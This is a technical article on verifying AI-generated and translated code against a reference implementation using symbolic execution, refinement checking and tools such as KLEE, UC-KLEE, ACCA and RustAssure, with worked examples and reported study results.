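# Using symbolic execution and round-trip execution to check whether AI-generated code matches a reference implementation

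## What it means for generated code to match a reference

When a language model writes or translates code, often only an English description and a few tests are available to judge the result. Sometimes, though, a trusted program, called the reference implementation, already does the same job. One can then ask whether the two programs behave alike, instead of whether the new code does what somebody wanted. Compiler researchers have studied how to check this kind of match for decades under the name translation validation, which means checking each output of a compiler instead of proving the compiler itself correct.

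Benchmarks for code generation are one source of references, since many include a solution to each task. *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues, 2023) presents a symbolic checker named ACCA and uses 5,900 pairs of an English description and a short piece of assembly code from published exploits. It treats the published code as the correct answer when grading a model's code.

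Migration is another source of reference implementations. Much old software is in C, which relies on the programmer to prevent memory errors, and many of its owners would like to move it to Rust, whose compiler rules out most such errors. The original C program then serves as the reference for the Rust version. Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, had a language model translate 519 C programs, about 13 lines long on average, and then tried to prove each translation faithful.

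When a model refactors or optimises code, the reference is the previous version. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a loop that draws the Mandelbrot set. The optimised version saves multiplications by storing the squares of x and y for reuse and computing 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y². The two versions share few lines, but they compute the same totals in exact arithmetic. Floating-point rounding could make the totals differ, and people disagree about whether a difference in the last digit should count as a mismatch.

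### Inputs and observations

Let f be the reference and g the generated program. They are functionally equivalent on a domain D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. This definition does not specify which inputs belong in D or what the equals sign compares.

The input domain D is the set of inputs on which the two programs have to agree. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several candidate solutions to the same programming problem. In one problem, the inputs are lists of 1 to 13 integers, each between −9 and 9. On the list [0, 0, −1], one candidate returns 0 and another returns 1. This list is a counterexample, a valid input on which the programs behave differently, so the two are not equivalent. If they differed only on the empty list, they would count as equivalent, because the problem excludes empty lists.

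Most code does not state its domain this clearly. For example, a C function that takes a pointer to an array and a separate length is meant to be called only with the array's true length, but its signature doesn't enforce this. Someone has to supply the condition. Kim and colleagues wrote such conditions by hand for each of their programs, such as "this integer is positive" or "this list is nonempty".

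The definition must also specify what counts as equal. Cho and colleagues use f(x) to mean the return value, any exception, and any change the function makes to the objects it received. Two functions that return the same sorted copy of a list therefore differ if only one of them also sorts the caller's original list, even though their return values match. Wang and colleagues include termination in their definition, so on each admissible input the two programs must either both stop with the same output or both run forever. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* goes further still.

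The test in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) is even stricter because it compares the final values of the variables inside the two programs, including those that no outside program can see. A rewrite that only changes how a function stores intermediate results can fail this test even if it behaves the same as the original in use.

### When the reference allows more than one answer

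Equality presupposes that the reference has one definite answer for each input, and C programs often lack one. The C standard has a category of undefined behaviour, which covers errors "for which this document imposes no requirements", in the wording that Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, quotes from it. Overflow of a signed integer is a common case:

```c
int grows(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }
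```

This returns 1 for every x except possibly the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, where x + 1 does not fit. On hardware that wraps around to the most negative number, the result would be 0. But the standard lets a compiler assume that overflow never happens, so many compilers replace the comparison with "true" and give 1. The standard allows either result, and it would also allow a crash.

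Suppose a model translates this function into Rust using wrapping addition, so that the Rust version returns false on the largest integer. The C version has no single value at that input, so it makes no sense to ask whether the two are equal there. The usual solution is to check for refinement instead. The new program refines the original if the original allows every behaviour of the new program. The C function allows any behaviour on the largest integer, so the Rust function refines it. If the original allows exactly one behaviour on each input, refinement is the same as equivalence.

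Refinement works in one direction only. A translation may settle behavior the original left open, but it must preserve any behavior the original defined. *CrossTL* (Niketan, Shrivastva and colleagues, 2025) examines the same comparison in GLSL, a language for graphics processors that defines integer addition to wrap, so the result for the largest integer must be 0. Several translators copy the expression unchanged into Apple's Metal language, which leaves overflow undefined. The translation compiles cleanly, but Apple's compiler turns the expression into 1, which is wrong.

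The same gap exists between C and machine code. Division by zero is undefined in C, but the division instruction on 64-bit ARM processors returns zero. *DeCompCert* (2026), a verified decompiler that reconstructs C source from machine code, can produce an expression x/y that compiles back to exactly the original instruction, even though C guarantees nothing for y = 0. Its theorem of exact equivalence therefore applies only when the reconstructed C program has no undefined behaviour.

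### Why no procedure decides every case

One might hope for a tool that takes any two programs and always answers correctly whether they are equivalent. No such tool can exist, and the argument is short. Suppose we had one. Take any program M and any input w, and write two small programs:

```
p(a):  return 1
q(a):  run M on w, then return 1
```

The program p returns 1 on every input. The program q does the same if program M halts on input w, and otherwise never returns. So if the tool could decide whether p and q match, it could also decide whether M halts on w. Machiry's *Undecidability of Program Properties* presents this reduction and the result it rests on, Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no program can decide halting in general. If a program H could, one could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text, and then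 does the opposite. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it does not halt, which is impossible.

Equivalence is undecidable in general even for programs that always halt, if their inputs are unbounded. Let q′(n) run M on w for n steps and return 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise, and let p′(n) always return 0. Both programs halt on every n, and they are equivalent exactly when M never halts on w, so deciding their equivalence would solve the halting problem.

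If the domain is finite and the programs always halt, it is possible in principle to try every input. But two 32-bit arguments already give about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take almost 600 years to check at a billion comparisons a second. Other methods are often much faster, but the exact problem is coNP-hard, as *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) notes, so nobody expects a method that is fast on all cases.

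These results concern all pairs of programs at once, so a tool can still succeed on particular ones. Kim and colleagues proved 486 of their 519 translations correct, including some with loops. Every tool still has limits. Some restrict the programs they accept. PolyCheck, which *HEC* (2025) discusses as earlier work, handles only affine programs, roughly those whose loop bounds and array positions are linear formulas. Others stop early. Cho and colleagues search for a counterexample for up to 15 seconds and treat the pair as equivalent if they find none. A tool can also return no verdict, as Kim and colleagues' system did on seven programs with features it did not support.

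### Why similar text is weak evidence

Because behaviour is so hard to compare, researchers who evaluate code generators have often compared text instead. BLEU-4, a score from machine translation, measures how many runs of up to four consecutive tokens the generated code shares with the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short. Edit similarity is based on how many single-character changes it takes to turn one text into the other. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the texts are identical.

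Cotroneo and colleagues show with two small examples how badly this can go. In the first, the task is to copy the contents of register EAX, one of the processor's storage slots, into register EDX. The ordinary way is a single "mov" instruction. A model could also write:

```
push EAX
pop EDX
```

Pushing the value onto the stack and popping it into EDX copies it correctly, but the code scores 0.11 on BLEU-4 and 0.31 on edit similarity.

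In the second example the task is to clear EDX and put 5 into its lowest byte. That byte has a name of its own, DL, so the reference reads:

```
xor EDX, EDX
mov DL, 5
```

Suppose the model writes BL where the reference has DL. BL is the lowest byte of a different register, EBX. The program now leaves EDX at 0 instead of 5 and overwrites part of EBX, whatever the registers held beforehand. It scores 0.65 on BLEU-4 and 0.96 on edit similarity, both far higher than the scores of the program that works, even though it fails every time.

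Any score that compares text can mislead, because a small change in text can make a large change in behaviour. The assembly instructions "je" and "jne" differ by one letter and jump under opposite conditions, while "je" and "jz" are two names for the same jump. The copying example also shows that "behaviour" needs a definition. "Push" leaves a copy of the value in memory just below the top of the stack, so a check that compared every byte of memory would also reject the correct program.

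### False alarms and missed differences

A false alarm is a reported mismatch between two programs that agree in every way that matters. A missed difference is a real mismatch that a check fails to detect. A text-similarity check with any sensible threshold would raise a false alarm on the first register example and miss the difference in the second.

Checks that look at behaviour also make both errors. Kim and colleagues ran an older tool, VERT, on their 519 C-to-Rust translations. VERT tests each translation on random inputs, then searches exhaustively up to a bound. It reported counterexamples for 120 translations that the researchers had proved correct, and all 120 were false alarms. In 65 cases the input lay outside the domain, such as an array passed with the wrong length. In another 32, VERT required strict equality instead of refinement, so it rejected Rust programs that stop with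 an error where the C program has undefined behaviour. The remaining 23 came from faulty preprocessing. Most of these false alarms therefore came from how VERT handled the domain and refinement, as defined above, and a better search would not have removed them.

Checks tend to miss differences that appear only on untested inputs. One of the C programs in the same study stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. Given a string of 2³² + 3 characters, it computes a length of 3 and copies three characters. The Rust translation truncates the length in the same way but then loops over the whole string, runs past the end of its array and aborts. A check that tries only strings of ordinary length will not detect this difference. A tool's design can also cause it to miss differences. *Faultless* (2026), a checker for code that neural networks reconstruct from machine code, can report two functions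 as equivalent even though they write different values to memory inside a loop.

The rates of missed differences and false alarms mean little separately, because a tool could avoid every missed difference by rejecting all pairs, or every false alarm by accepting them all. Which error is worse depends on the use, since a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time and a missed difference can put a wrong program into service.

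People who check generated code against a reference hold four broad views of how much evidence is enough. Some accept a match if they run both programs on symbolic unknowns instead of concrete values and find no input on which the programs differ within a set limit on time or steps. Others rely on a round trip, applying an operation and then its inverse, such as decompiling a program and compiling it again, and comparing the result with the starting point. A third group runs both programs on sampled inputs or asks a language model for its judgement, which takes less computation, and accepts some chance of error. The strictest view requires a proof that covers every execution on every valid input, however long the execution runs.

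## Comparing two programs path by path with symbolic execution

An ordinary test shows what a program does on one input. Symbolic execution runs the program on a symbol, such as n, that can stand for any number, and carries the symbol through the computation as in algebra. If the program adds 3 to its argument and doubles the result, the run ends with the expression 2(n + 3), which gives the answer for every n.

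*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) presents symbolic execution as a practical middle way between testing, which gives no assurance about untried inputs, and formal proof, which was too laborious for routine use. Its first example computes the sum of three numbers by adding A and B, adding B and C, adding those two totals, and subtracting B. An ordinary run on 1, 3 and 5 returns 9, while a symbolic run on three unknowns returns their sum, which establishes the result for all integers.

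### Branches and path conditions

One run covers every input here only because the program has no branches. When a program reaches an "if" that depends on an unknown, some inputs may take one branch and some the other. The symbolic executor therefore keeps a path condition for each path, which is a formula that an input must satisfy to reach the current point on that path. The formula starts as "true" because every input reaches the start of the program.

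At a branch with condition q, the executor checks whether the path condition implies q or implies "not q". If either holds, all inputs on this path take the same side of the branch, and execution continues there. Otherwise the run forks into two independent copies. One adds q to its path condition and takes the "then" side, and the other adds "not q" and takes the "else" side. Each path that reaches the end of the program produces a path condition and an expression for the output.

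King pointed out that each path condition has at least one input that satisfies it, because the executor never enters a branch that no input could reach. He also pointed out that no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths, because where the paths split, one condition gained q and the other gained "not q". The paths therefore divide the inputs into non-overlapping groups, and on each group the program computes one formula.

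His larger example is a binary search for a value X in a sorted array. For an array of five unknown elements, the search has eleven paths, since X can equal any of the five or fall into one of the six gaps before, between and after them. Eleven symbolic runs therefore cover every sorted array of length five. If the length is also unknown, the number of paths is infinite, and a tool has to stop before exploring them all.

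King used a theorem prover to work out which way a branch could go. Current tools use an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula or shows that none exist.

### The question for the solver

To compare a generated program with its reference, a checker runs both on the same symbolic inputs and collects the paths of each. Each path through the reference has a condition P and an output r, and each path through the generated code has a condition Q and an output s. For each pair of paths, the solver checks whether some input x in the domain D satisfies both P(x) and Q(x) and makes r(x) differ from s(x).

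If the solver returns such an x, it is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running both programs on it. If the solver shows that no such x exists, the programs agree on every input that takes these two paths, though there may be no such inputs.

If the solver runs out of time, the comparison doesn't show whether the two programs are equivalent, and tools differ in what they record. Cho and colleagues count the pair as equivalent. Cotroneo and colleagues stop after 100 execution steps and mark the generated code as wrong, because they expect a correct snippet of a few assembly instructions to have finished by then.

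If the solver proves that no pair of paths gives different outputs on the same input, and the paths of both programs cover all of D, then the programs agree on all of D, because each input follows exactly one path through each program. King noted that, similarly, symbolically executing every path of a single program proves it correct against its specification, provided the number of paths is finite.

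The comparison has to assume that inputs are within the domain. Cho and colleagues add the domain's limits, such as "the list has at most 13 elements", directly to the solver's formulas, so the solver treats any path that violates them as impossible. They avoid writing the limits as assertions at the top of each function because a failed assertion is itself an outcome, so each assertion would add failure paths that use up the solver's time.

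### One example in full

Take a reference and a generated version that differ in a single number:

```python
def reference(n):
    if n <= 99:
        return 0
    return n // 10

def generated(n):
    if n <= 100:
        return 0
    return n // 10
```

Here n // 10 is n divided by 10 and rounded down, and the domain is all 32-bit signed integers. Each function has two paths, which makes four pairs:

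| Path in the reference | Path in the generated code | Inputs on both paths | Outputs | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n ≤ 99 | n ≤ 100 | all n up to 99 | 0 and 0 | no difference |
| n ≤ 99 | n > 100 | none | – | impossible pair |
| n > 99 | n ≤ 100 | only n = 100 | n // 10 and 0 | n = 100 |
| n > 99 | n > 100 | all n from 101 | n // 10 and n // 10 | no difference |

On n = 100, the reference returns 10 and the generated code returns 0. The solver also establishes that the two programs behave the same on every other input.

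A uniformly random 32-bit input has about a 2.3 in 10 billion chance of hitting the counterexample, so even a billion random tests would miss it about four times in five. *KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) presented a symbolic executor for C programs and compared it with random testing on 15 standard Unix tools. The random tests quickly covered the easy cases and then kept repeating them. A programmer who knows the rule would probably try 99 and 100 and find this particular bug by hand. The solver can find it without being given the rule, because the two path conditions already contain both boundaries.

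In practice a checker can run the reference first and then run the generated code while keeping the path condition. If the path condition includes n ≤ 99, then n ≤ 100 must hold, so the second program does not fork and the impossible pair never comes up. *Faultless*, the checker for reconstructed machine code, also merges paths that reach the same point in a program. The reference's result becomes one expression, "0 if n ≤ 99, otherwise n // 10", and a single comparison with the generated code's expression gives the same counterexample. Merging slows the growth in the number of paths but makes the formulas larger.

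Cadar and colleagues give a case where the outputs look different, which makes them harder to compare than in the example above. One function returns the remainder of x divided by y. The other first tests whether y is a power of two and, if so, returns x & (y − 1), which keeps only the lowest bits of x. For x = 29 and y = 8, both return 5. The solver shows that the two formulas agree for every x and every power of two, which lets KLEE prove the functions equal for all nonzero y. KLEE produces a separate test input for y = 0, where the division fails.

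Such a proof needs bit-exact arithmetic. King's idealised integers had no size limit, so they never overflowed, whereas KLEE represents 32-bit numbers as 32 bits.

### Three ways to compare outcomes

One of three methods is to use the solver to find a difference. Cotroneo and colleagues instead compare final machine states, because a fragment of assembly code has no return value. Their tool, ACCA, gives both programs the same symbolic registers and flags (single bits that record facts such as whether the last result was zero). At the end of every path, it lists the registers, flags, stack values and path condition. It treats the programs as equivalent if each final state of one has a counterpart in the other.

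When all the states match, the programs compute the same results under the same conditions, which is strong evidence that they are equivalent. A mismatch is much weaker evidence that they differ. For example, if the reference above had a separate branch that returned 0 for negative numbers, it would behave identically but have three final states instead of two, and ACCA requires the numbers to be equal. The method also treats every register as output, so two correct programs fail to match if they keep an intermediate value in different registers. ACCA's inputs have at most 18 instructions, which leaves limited room for such variations.

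The solver query avoids this problem because it compares each path with every path of the other program, however the two programs divide up the inputs. For each pair of paths, it gives either a counterexample or a proof that no shared input produces different outputs. The drawback is computing time. Cadar and colleagues found that constraint solving took up 92% of KLEE's running time before they optimised it. They then split each formula into independent parts and reused earlier answers, which cut the average run from 300 seconds to 20.

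The third method measures how far apart the output expressions are. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses it to compare C functions with Rust translations written by a language model. It runs both versions in KLEE, represents each symbolic output as a graph of operations and values, and computes the graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. In one example, both versions add 40 to a character code, but the Rust compiler also inserts steps that widen the integer to detect overflow. *RustAssure* deletes such steps from the graph before measuring the distance.

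A distance of zero means that both programs return the same formula, provided that the clean-up removed nothing important. A positive distance doesn't prove that the programs differ, since n + n and 2n have different graphs but equal values. A small distance doesn't mean that they behave similarly either, since n // 10 and n // 11 differ in one node but disagree on almost every large n. A reviewer can still use the distance to find suspicious functions and the graphs to help locate the discrepancy. Bai and Palit chose this measure over a solver to keep the implementation simple, and name strict equivalence checking with a solver as future work.

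### Memory and pointers

Symbolic execution handles symbolic numbers easily, but symbolic addresses are harder. If a program writes 7 to a[0] and then reads a[i] for an unknown i, the result is 7 when i is 0 and otherwise whatever a[i] held before. King described two remedies in 1976 and remarked that "neither is very satisfactory". The executor can split the run into one case for each possible element, or it can keep a conditional value, "7 if i = 0, otherwise the old contents".

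Both remedies are still in use. When a pointer could refer to any of N objects, KLEE splits the run into N copies and assumes a different object in each. *Faultless* keeps conditional values instead. To read a[i], it searches backwards through the earlier writes to the array and uses the solver to check whether each one could have written to position i. If the path condition includes i > 0, the search skips the write to a[0]. If i is certainly 0, the search stops at that write and returns 7.

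KLEE also stores each object as a separate array instead of treating memory as one long array of bytes, because solvers could rarely handle the formulas that a single array produces. Before each read or write, it checks whether the address could lie outside the object, and before each division, whether the divisor could be zero. Each check adds a branch, with one path where the error occurs and one where it does not.

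A function that takes a pointer raises a further question: what does the pointer lead to? The tester could build a linked list or a tree by hand, but would then have to decide how many elements it has and which of them are equal. In 2011 Ramos and Engler, in *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, extended KLEE into a checker for pairs of C functions, UC-KLEE, which builds these structures on demand. They demonstrate it on two functions:

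```c
int add(foo *f, int v)     { f->val = f->val + v; return f->val; }
int add_bad(foo *f, int v) { f->val = f->val + 1; return f->val; }
```

Both f and v start as unknowns. When `add` first uses f, the pointer could be null, so the run forks. On the null path `add` crashes. UC-KLEE then runs `add_bad` under the same path condition, and it crashes too, which counts as equal behaviour. On the other path UC-KLEE creates a new object full of unknowns and makes f point to it. After `add` finishes, UC-KLEE undoes its changes to memory but keeps the path condition, so that `add_bad` starts from the same state. It then compares the return values and everything reachable from the arguments. The field holds its old value plus v after `add` and its old value plus 1 after `add_bad`, so the solver returns some v other than 1 as the counterexample.

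UC-KLEE accepts pointers with different addresses if they point to the same position in objects with equal contents. C does not record the length of an array, so when building inputs the tool guesses 8 bytes and doubles the guess, up to 2 kilobytes, if the code reads further. It also assumes that a new object never overlaps an existing one, so it cannot exercise code that checks for overlap. Bai and Palit follow chains of pointers up to ten levels deep.

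### Calls to other functions

When code calls another function, a checker can execute that function symbolically too. This is exact, but it adds the called function's paths to the caller's and requires the called function's code. For calls to the operating system, Cadar and colleagues wrote substitute models, about 2,500 lines of C that imitate roughly 40 system calls. If a program opens a file with an unknown name and the model contains one symbolic file, the run forks into a path where the file opens and a path where opening fails. These models are part of the trusted base, the tools and models that must be correct for a verdict to be valid.

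The alternative is to replace the called function with an unknown, usually an uninterpreted function, which is constrained only to return equal results for equal arguments. RVT and SymDiff, two older equivalence checkers, handle calls this way, according to *PEQcheck* (2021). Differential symbolic execution, a method from 2008, does the same with code that did not change between two versions, as *PASDA* (2023) explains. This suits a refactoring that changes a few lines of a long function, although the method must still analyse both versions completely before giving a verdict.

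Replacing a function call with an uninterpreted function assumes that the result depends only on the arguments, which is false for a random number generator. If one program returns rand() − rand() and the other returns 0, the solver will find them equal. The same error can occur when the called function reads and updates a global counter that the checker ignores.

Comparing programs path by path also assumes that the functions they call behave alike. In a translation from C to Rust, the C function calls a C helper and the Rust function calls a translated one. Bai and Palit make every outside call return a symbolic value, so they can check a Rust function even when the helper it calls does not compile. A match then means that the Rust function is correct, provided that its helper is also correct.

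If a call returned an unknown unrelated to its arguments, a program could pass the wrong argument unnoticed. *Faultless* therefore pairs up the calls in the two programs. Two calls match only if they receive the same arguments, the memory reachable from those arguments has the same contents, and the calls happen under equivalent conditions. *Faultless* does not compare the order of the calls, so a function that prints "a" and then "b" matches one that prints "b" and then "a". It ignores order because it analyzes one function at a time and cannot determine which calls have side effects. Assuming that all of them do would make it reject many harmless rewrites. For the same reason, it assumes that called functions neither read nor write global variables.

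Unknowns can also cause false alarms. Suppose the reference calls a library function for the absolute value of n, and the generated code computes it directly. If the checker replaces the library call with an uninterpreted function, the solver can have that function return 17 for an input of 3 and report a difference that no real run would show. A checker that uses unknowns this way has to test its counterexamples on the real programs or report only that it could not show equivalence, which is how *Faultless* words its negative verdict.

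### A checker for pairs of C functions

Cadar and colleagues had already used KLEE to compare 67 whole programs from GNU Coreutils, the standard Unix utilities, with their counterparts in BusyBox, a compact replacement for small devices. Both versions received the same symbolic arguments and files, and KLEE compared what they printed. The comparison showed that the BusyBox version of `comm`, which compares two files line by line, could treat different files as identical. The developers promptly fixed that error and two other serious ones. Most of the other mismatches in the researchers' published sample came from features that one version lacked.

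Ramos and Engler claim that UC-KLEE gives "guarantees far beyond those possible with testing", yet "often requires less work than writing even a single test case". The guarantees are stronger because the solver covers all the values on a path, whereas a test covers one. It can take less work because the reference program serves as the specification, which somebody normally has to write for formal verification. The user supplies only the names of two functions, and may later have to state which differences are harmless, but only after the tool has reported one.

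They tested the claim on C standard libraries, allowing ten minutes for each function. One experiment compared two independent libraries, Newlib and uClibc, and another compared two successive versions of uClibc. A third compared the same uClibc functions compiled with and without optimisation, and the last compared each function with an identical copy.

| Comparison | Pairs | Equivalent up to the size limit | Difference reported | No difference before time ran out | Tool limitation |
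|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newlib and uClibc | 143 | 66 | 57 | 15 | 5 |
| Two versions of uClibc | 203 | 84 | 20 | 30 | 69 |
| Unoptimised and optimised uClibc | 622 | 335 | 70 | 85 | 132 |
| Identical copies | 622 | 335 | 12 | 91 | 184 |

The 66 equivalent pairs from the two libraries include functions whose code looks very different. Newlib finds the lowest set bit of a number by checking one bit after another in a loop, while uClibc halves the search range four times. UC-KLEE explored all 33 paths in 6.8 seconds and found no difference.

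At least 7 of the 57 differences were real bugs. For example, Newlib's `remove` failed on directories, which the standard requires it to delete. Other differences were harmless. The C standard lets `isdigit` return any nonzero number for "yes", and the two libraries return different ones. A five-line filter that converted every nonzero result to 1 and skipped inputs outside the range the standard allows removed the mismatches for `isdigit` and 11 similar functions.

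Ramos and Engler state that the equivalence guarantee covers only the paths the tool has explored. When the tool explores every path, the guarantee covers a single call with inputs up to a fixed size, which was 8 bytes in these experiments. The tool explored every path for 66 of 143 pairs in the first comparison and 84 of 203 in the second. For those pairs, the evidence is much stronger than any set of tests could give. For the others, the result is a counterexample or a partial search.

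Comparing a function with an identical copy tests the checker itself. The two always match, so all 12 reported differences point to faults in the checking, such as random variation between runs or errors in how UC-KLEE tracked pointers. Such reports helped Ramos and Engler debug the tool and led them to replace their first method of tracking pointers. The optimisation experiment exposed a fault in another part of the trusted base, the LLVM 2.6 compiler. Its optimised code for `memmem`, which searches for one block of bytes inside another, could report that the block was absent when it was there.

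## What symbolic comparison has found in AI-generated code

UC-KLEE was tested on functions written by people. Since 2023, researchers have also applied symbolic comparison to code from language models, both to grade the models and to catch errors before the code is used. ACCA, RustAssure and VERT all checked code from models released before 2025. Today's models far outperform those, so the models' scores are out of date, but the studies' findings about the checks themselves remain more relevant.

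### Grading short pieces of assembly code

Cotroneo and colleagues built ACCA to grade code that ordinary tests cannot handle. Many of their snippets are only one instruction long, and some jump to a label defined in another part of the program. ACCA first compares the generated text with the reference. If they are identical, it marks the snippet correct and stops. Otherwise it adds a starting point and an exit to make the snippet a complete program, then runs it through an assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code. If the assembler reports a missing label, ACCA adds a dummy label that jumps to the exit and tries again. If the assembler reports any other error, ACCA marks the snippet wrong.

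Snippets that assemble go to angr, a tool that symbolically executes machine code and sends its formulas to the SMT solver Z3. ACCA then compares the final machine states as described earlier, without using text scores. In the example of copying EAX into EDX, the "push" and "pop" version has low text scores, but it leaves the registers with the same values as the single "mov". In both cases, EDX holds the unknown value that EAX started with, and the other registers and the flags are unchanged.

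To test the grader, Cotroneo and colleagues set aside 590 of their 5,900 pairs and trained four models on most of the rest. One was Seq2Seq, a recurrent network, and the other three, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and PLBart, had been pretrained on large collections of code. A fifth model, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, received only instructions and one example. Each model wrote code for all 590 descriptions, producing 2,950 outputs. Three experts in assembly language and security judged each output against its English description, first separately and then together until they agreed on every one.

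ACCA and the human graders agreed on about 93% of the outputs. ACCA accepted 65% and the humans 71%. In about 99% of the disagreements, ACCA rejected a snippet that the humans accepted, often because the snippet satisfied the description in a different way from the reference.

Cotroneo and colleagues also computed how strongly each automatic grader's verdicts correlate with the human ones, output by output, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

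| Grader | Correlation with human verdicts, averaged over the five models |
|---|---|
| ACCA | 0.84 |
| Edit similarity | 0.69 |
| ChatGPT, given the reference | 0.64 |
| Identical text | 0.59 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 |
| Whether the snippet assembles | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT, given the English description | 0.34 |

Correlation with the human verdicts is more informative than the average score, because a grader can accept about the right share of outputs while accepting the wrong ones. On CodeBERT's outputs, ChatGPT with the English description accepted a share within 2 percentage points of the human graders' share, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections largely cancelled out. ACCA's share was 10 points off, but its correlation with the human verdicts was 0.78, compared with only 0.42 for ChatGPT.

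Symbolic execution settled fewer than half of the verdicts behind the 93% agreement between ACCA and the human graders. Judging by the gap between the exact-match and human scores, about 47% of the outputs were character-for-character copies of the reference, which ACCA accepts without running anything. Another 8% did not assemble. If ACCA and the humans agreed on all of those, the disagreements were all among the remaining 45%, which angr compared, and the agreement rate there was about 84%. ACCA is still a useful grader at that rate.

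Cotroneo and colleagues stress that ACCA needs no tests, complete programs or human effort, and that it always gives the same verdict on the same pair. When they asked ChatGPT the same grading questions three times, its answers varied in about 3% of cases. They assume that the references are correct, arguing that anyone who doubted them would also have to doubt the models' training data, which comes from the same collection.

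### Comparing C functions with Rust translations

ACCA compares two programs in the same language. Translating a program from C to Rust changes both its instructions and how it stores data, so two correct versions can leave different contents in memory. C marks a missing value with a null pointer, while safe Rust wraps the value in a type called Option. A C string is a row of bytes that ends in a zero, while a Rust string stores its length. The Rust compiler may also reorder the fields of a record to save space.

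RustAssure, the checker by Bai and Palit, handles these differences by making the Rust compiler lay out every record as C would and by extracting the underlying data from Option, string and vector types. When a function returns a pointer, RustAssure follows it and compares the symbolic contents of the memory it points to. Bai and Palit see this as an advantage over running both programs on concrete inputs, because the C and Rust versions return different addresses and a plain comparison of return values would report a mismatch.

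The system also produces the translations by sending a language model one C function at a time, with the type definitions the function needs. If the result does not compile, the system sends back the compiler's error message and asks for a correction. It also asks again if the code uses "unsafe" blocks, in which Rust relaxes some of its memory rules.

Bai and Palit ran RustAssure on five C codebases with 176 functions and about 4,500 lines in total: a CSV parser (libcsv), a URL parser, a PNG optimiser (optipng), a bitmap library and a text-encoding library (u8c). For every function that compiled, they compared each return value and each value written through a pointer in the C version with its Rust counterpart.

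| Model | Functions that compiled, of 176 | Outputs compared | Outputs with identical graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 158 (89.8%) | 328 | 237 (72%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 146 (83.0%) | 310 | 230 (74%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 124 (70.5%) | 253 | 180 (71%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 (48.3%) | 187 | 150 (80%) |

Bai and Palit describe the 72% in their summary as a share of functions, but their table counts outputs, and one function can have several. The share also leaves out functions that did not compile, so a model can get a higher percentage if its code for the harder functions fails to compile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest percentage, but GPT-4o produced far more matching outputs.

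### The error that the unit tests missed

RustAssure's most instructive finding concerns a u8c function that reads one character from a UTF-8 string. The C function returns the character's length in bytes and writes its code point through a pointer. If the bytes are invalid, it returns −1 and writes the first byte instead.

Given the two bytes C2 41, in hexadecimal, the C function and its translations by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all return −1, but the C function writes C2 and the translations write 02. C2 starts a two-byte character whose second byte must lie between 80 and BF, so 41 makes the sequence invalid. Before the C function detects the error, it strips the marker bits from C2, which leaves 02. One line near the end restores the original byte, and the translations lack that line.

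For invalid strings, the library's unit tests check only the return value, so they do not detect the difference between the two versions. RustAssure also compares the value behind the pointer and finds two different formulas. A program that uses the invalid byte, for example to report it to the user, would get the wrong byte from the Rust version.

Other errors are also easy to miss. One C function in libcsv sets a block size if the pointer it receives is not null. GPT-4o's translation sets it only if the old block size is not zero, so a parser whose block size starts at zero can never change it. In another function, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned a C "switch" into a Rust "match". A C "switch" continues into the next case unless the programmer stops it, but a Rust "match" runs only one case, so the translations skip work that the original performs. Across the four models, Bai and Palit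 count 12 distinct errors of this kind and 13 simple ones.

### Why a difference between graphs is not a counterexample

RustAssure measures the distance between two graphs instead of querying a solver, so when it finds a mismatch, it does not provide an input on which the programs behave differently. To confirm an error, a reviewer has to read both graphs, work out an input that should expose the difference, such as C2 41, and run both programs on it.

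Sometimes the comparison reports a mismatch even though no input makes the two versions behave differently. KLEE simplifies expressions as it runs, and it can simplify an array access differently in the C and Rust versions of a correct translation. Bai and Palit attribute their false alarms to this. They also warn that a C function with a memory error will not match a Rust version that lacks the error.

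Bai and Palit measured RustAssure's precision and recall on libcsv and u8c, whose translations they reviewed by hand. On libcsv, 36 of the 42 mismatches that RustAssure reported were real errors, a precision of 85.7%. On u8c, 15 of 17 were real, or 88.2%. They put recall, the share of real errors that the tool reports, at 100% for both libraries. Recall is harder to establish because it depends on knowing every error. They looked for missed errors using the libraries' existing tests, their own reading of the code and another tool, and found none.

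These figures may not carry over to the other codebases. In optipng, the largest of the five, 54 of the 162 outputs from GPT-4o's translation had a graph that differed from the original's. Bai and Palit list no semantic errors among the 54, but they leave out trivial mistakes such as empty function bodies, so it isn't clear how many of the differences came from real errors.

The other tool was Fluorine, which feeds the same generated inputs to both versions and compares the results. It detected only one of the 20 functions in which Bai and Palit had found semantic errors. This is weaker evidence for symbolic execution than it seems, because 14 of the failures occurred when Fluorine could not handle the type of an argument. The comparison is better evidence of which data types the two tools support than of whether concrete inputs could have exposed the errors. A test that set the block size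 of a fresh parser and then read it back would have caught the libcsv mistake.

### Building a reference in the target language

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) handles the difference in languages differently, by building a second reference in Rust. It compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that compilers for most major languages can produce. The tool rWasm then rewrites the WebAssembly as Rust using fixed rules. If the compiler and rWasm both work correctly, the Rust program behaves like the original.

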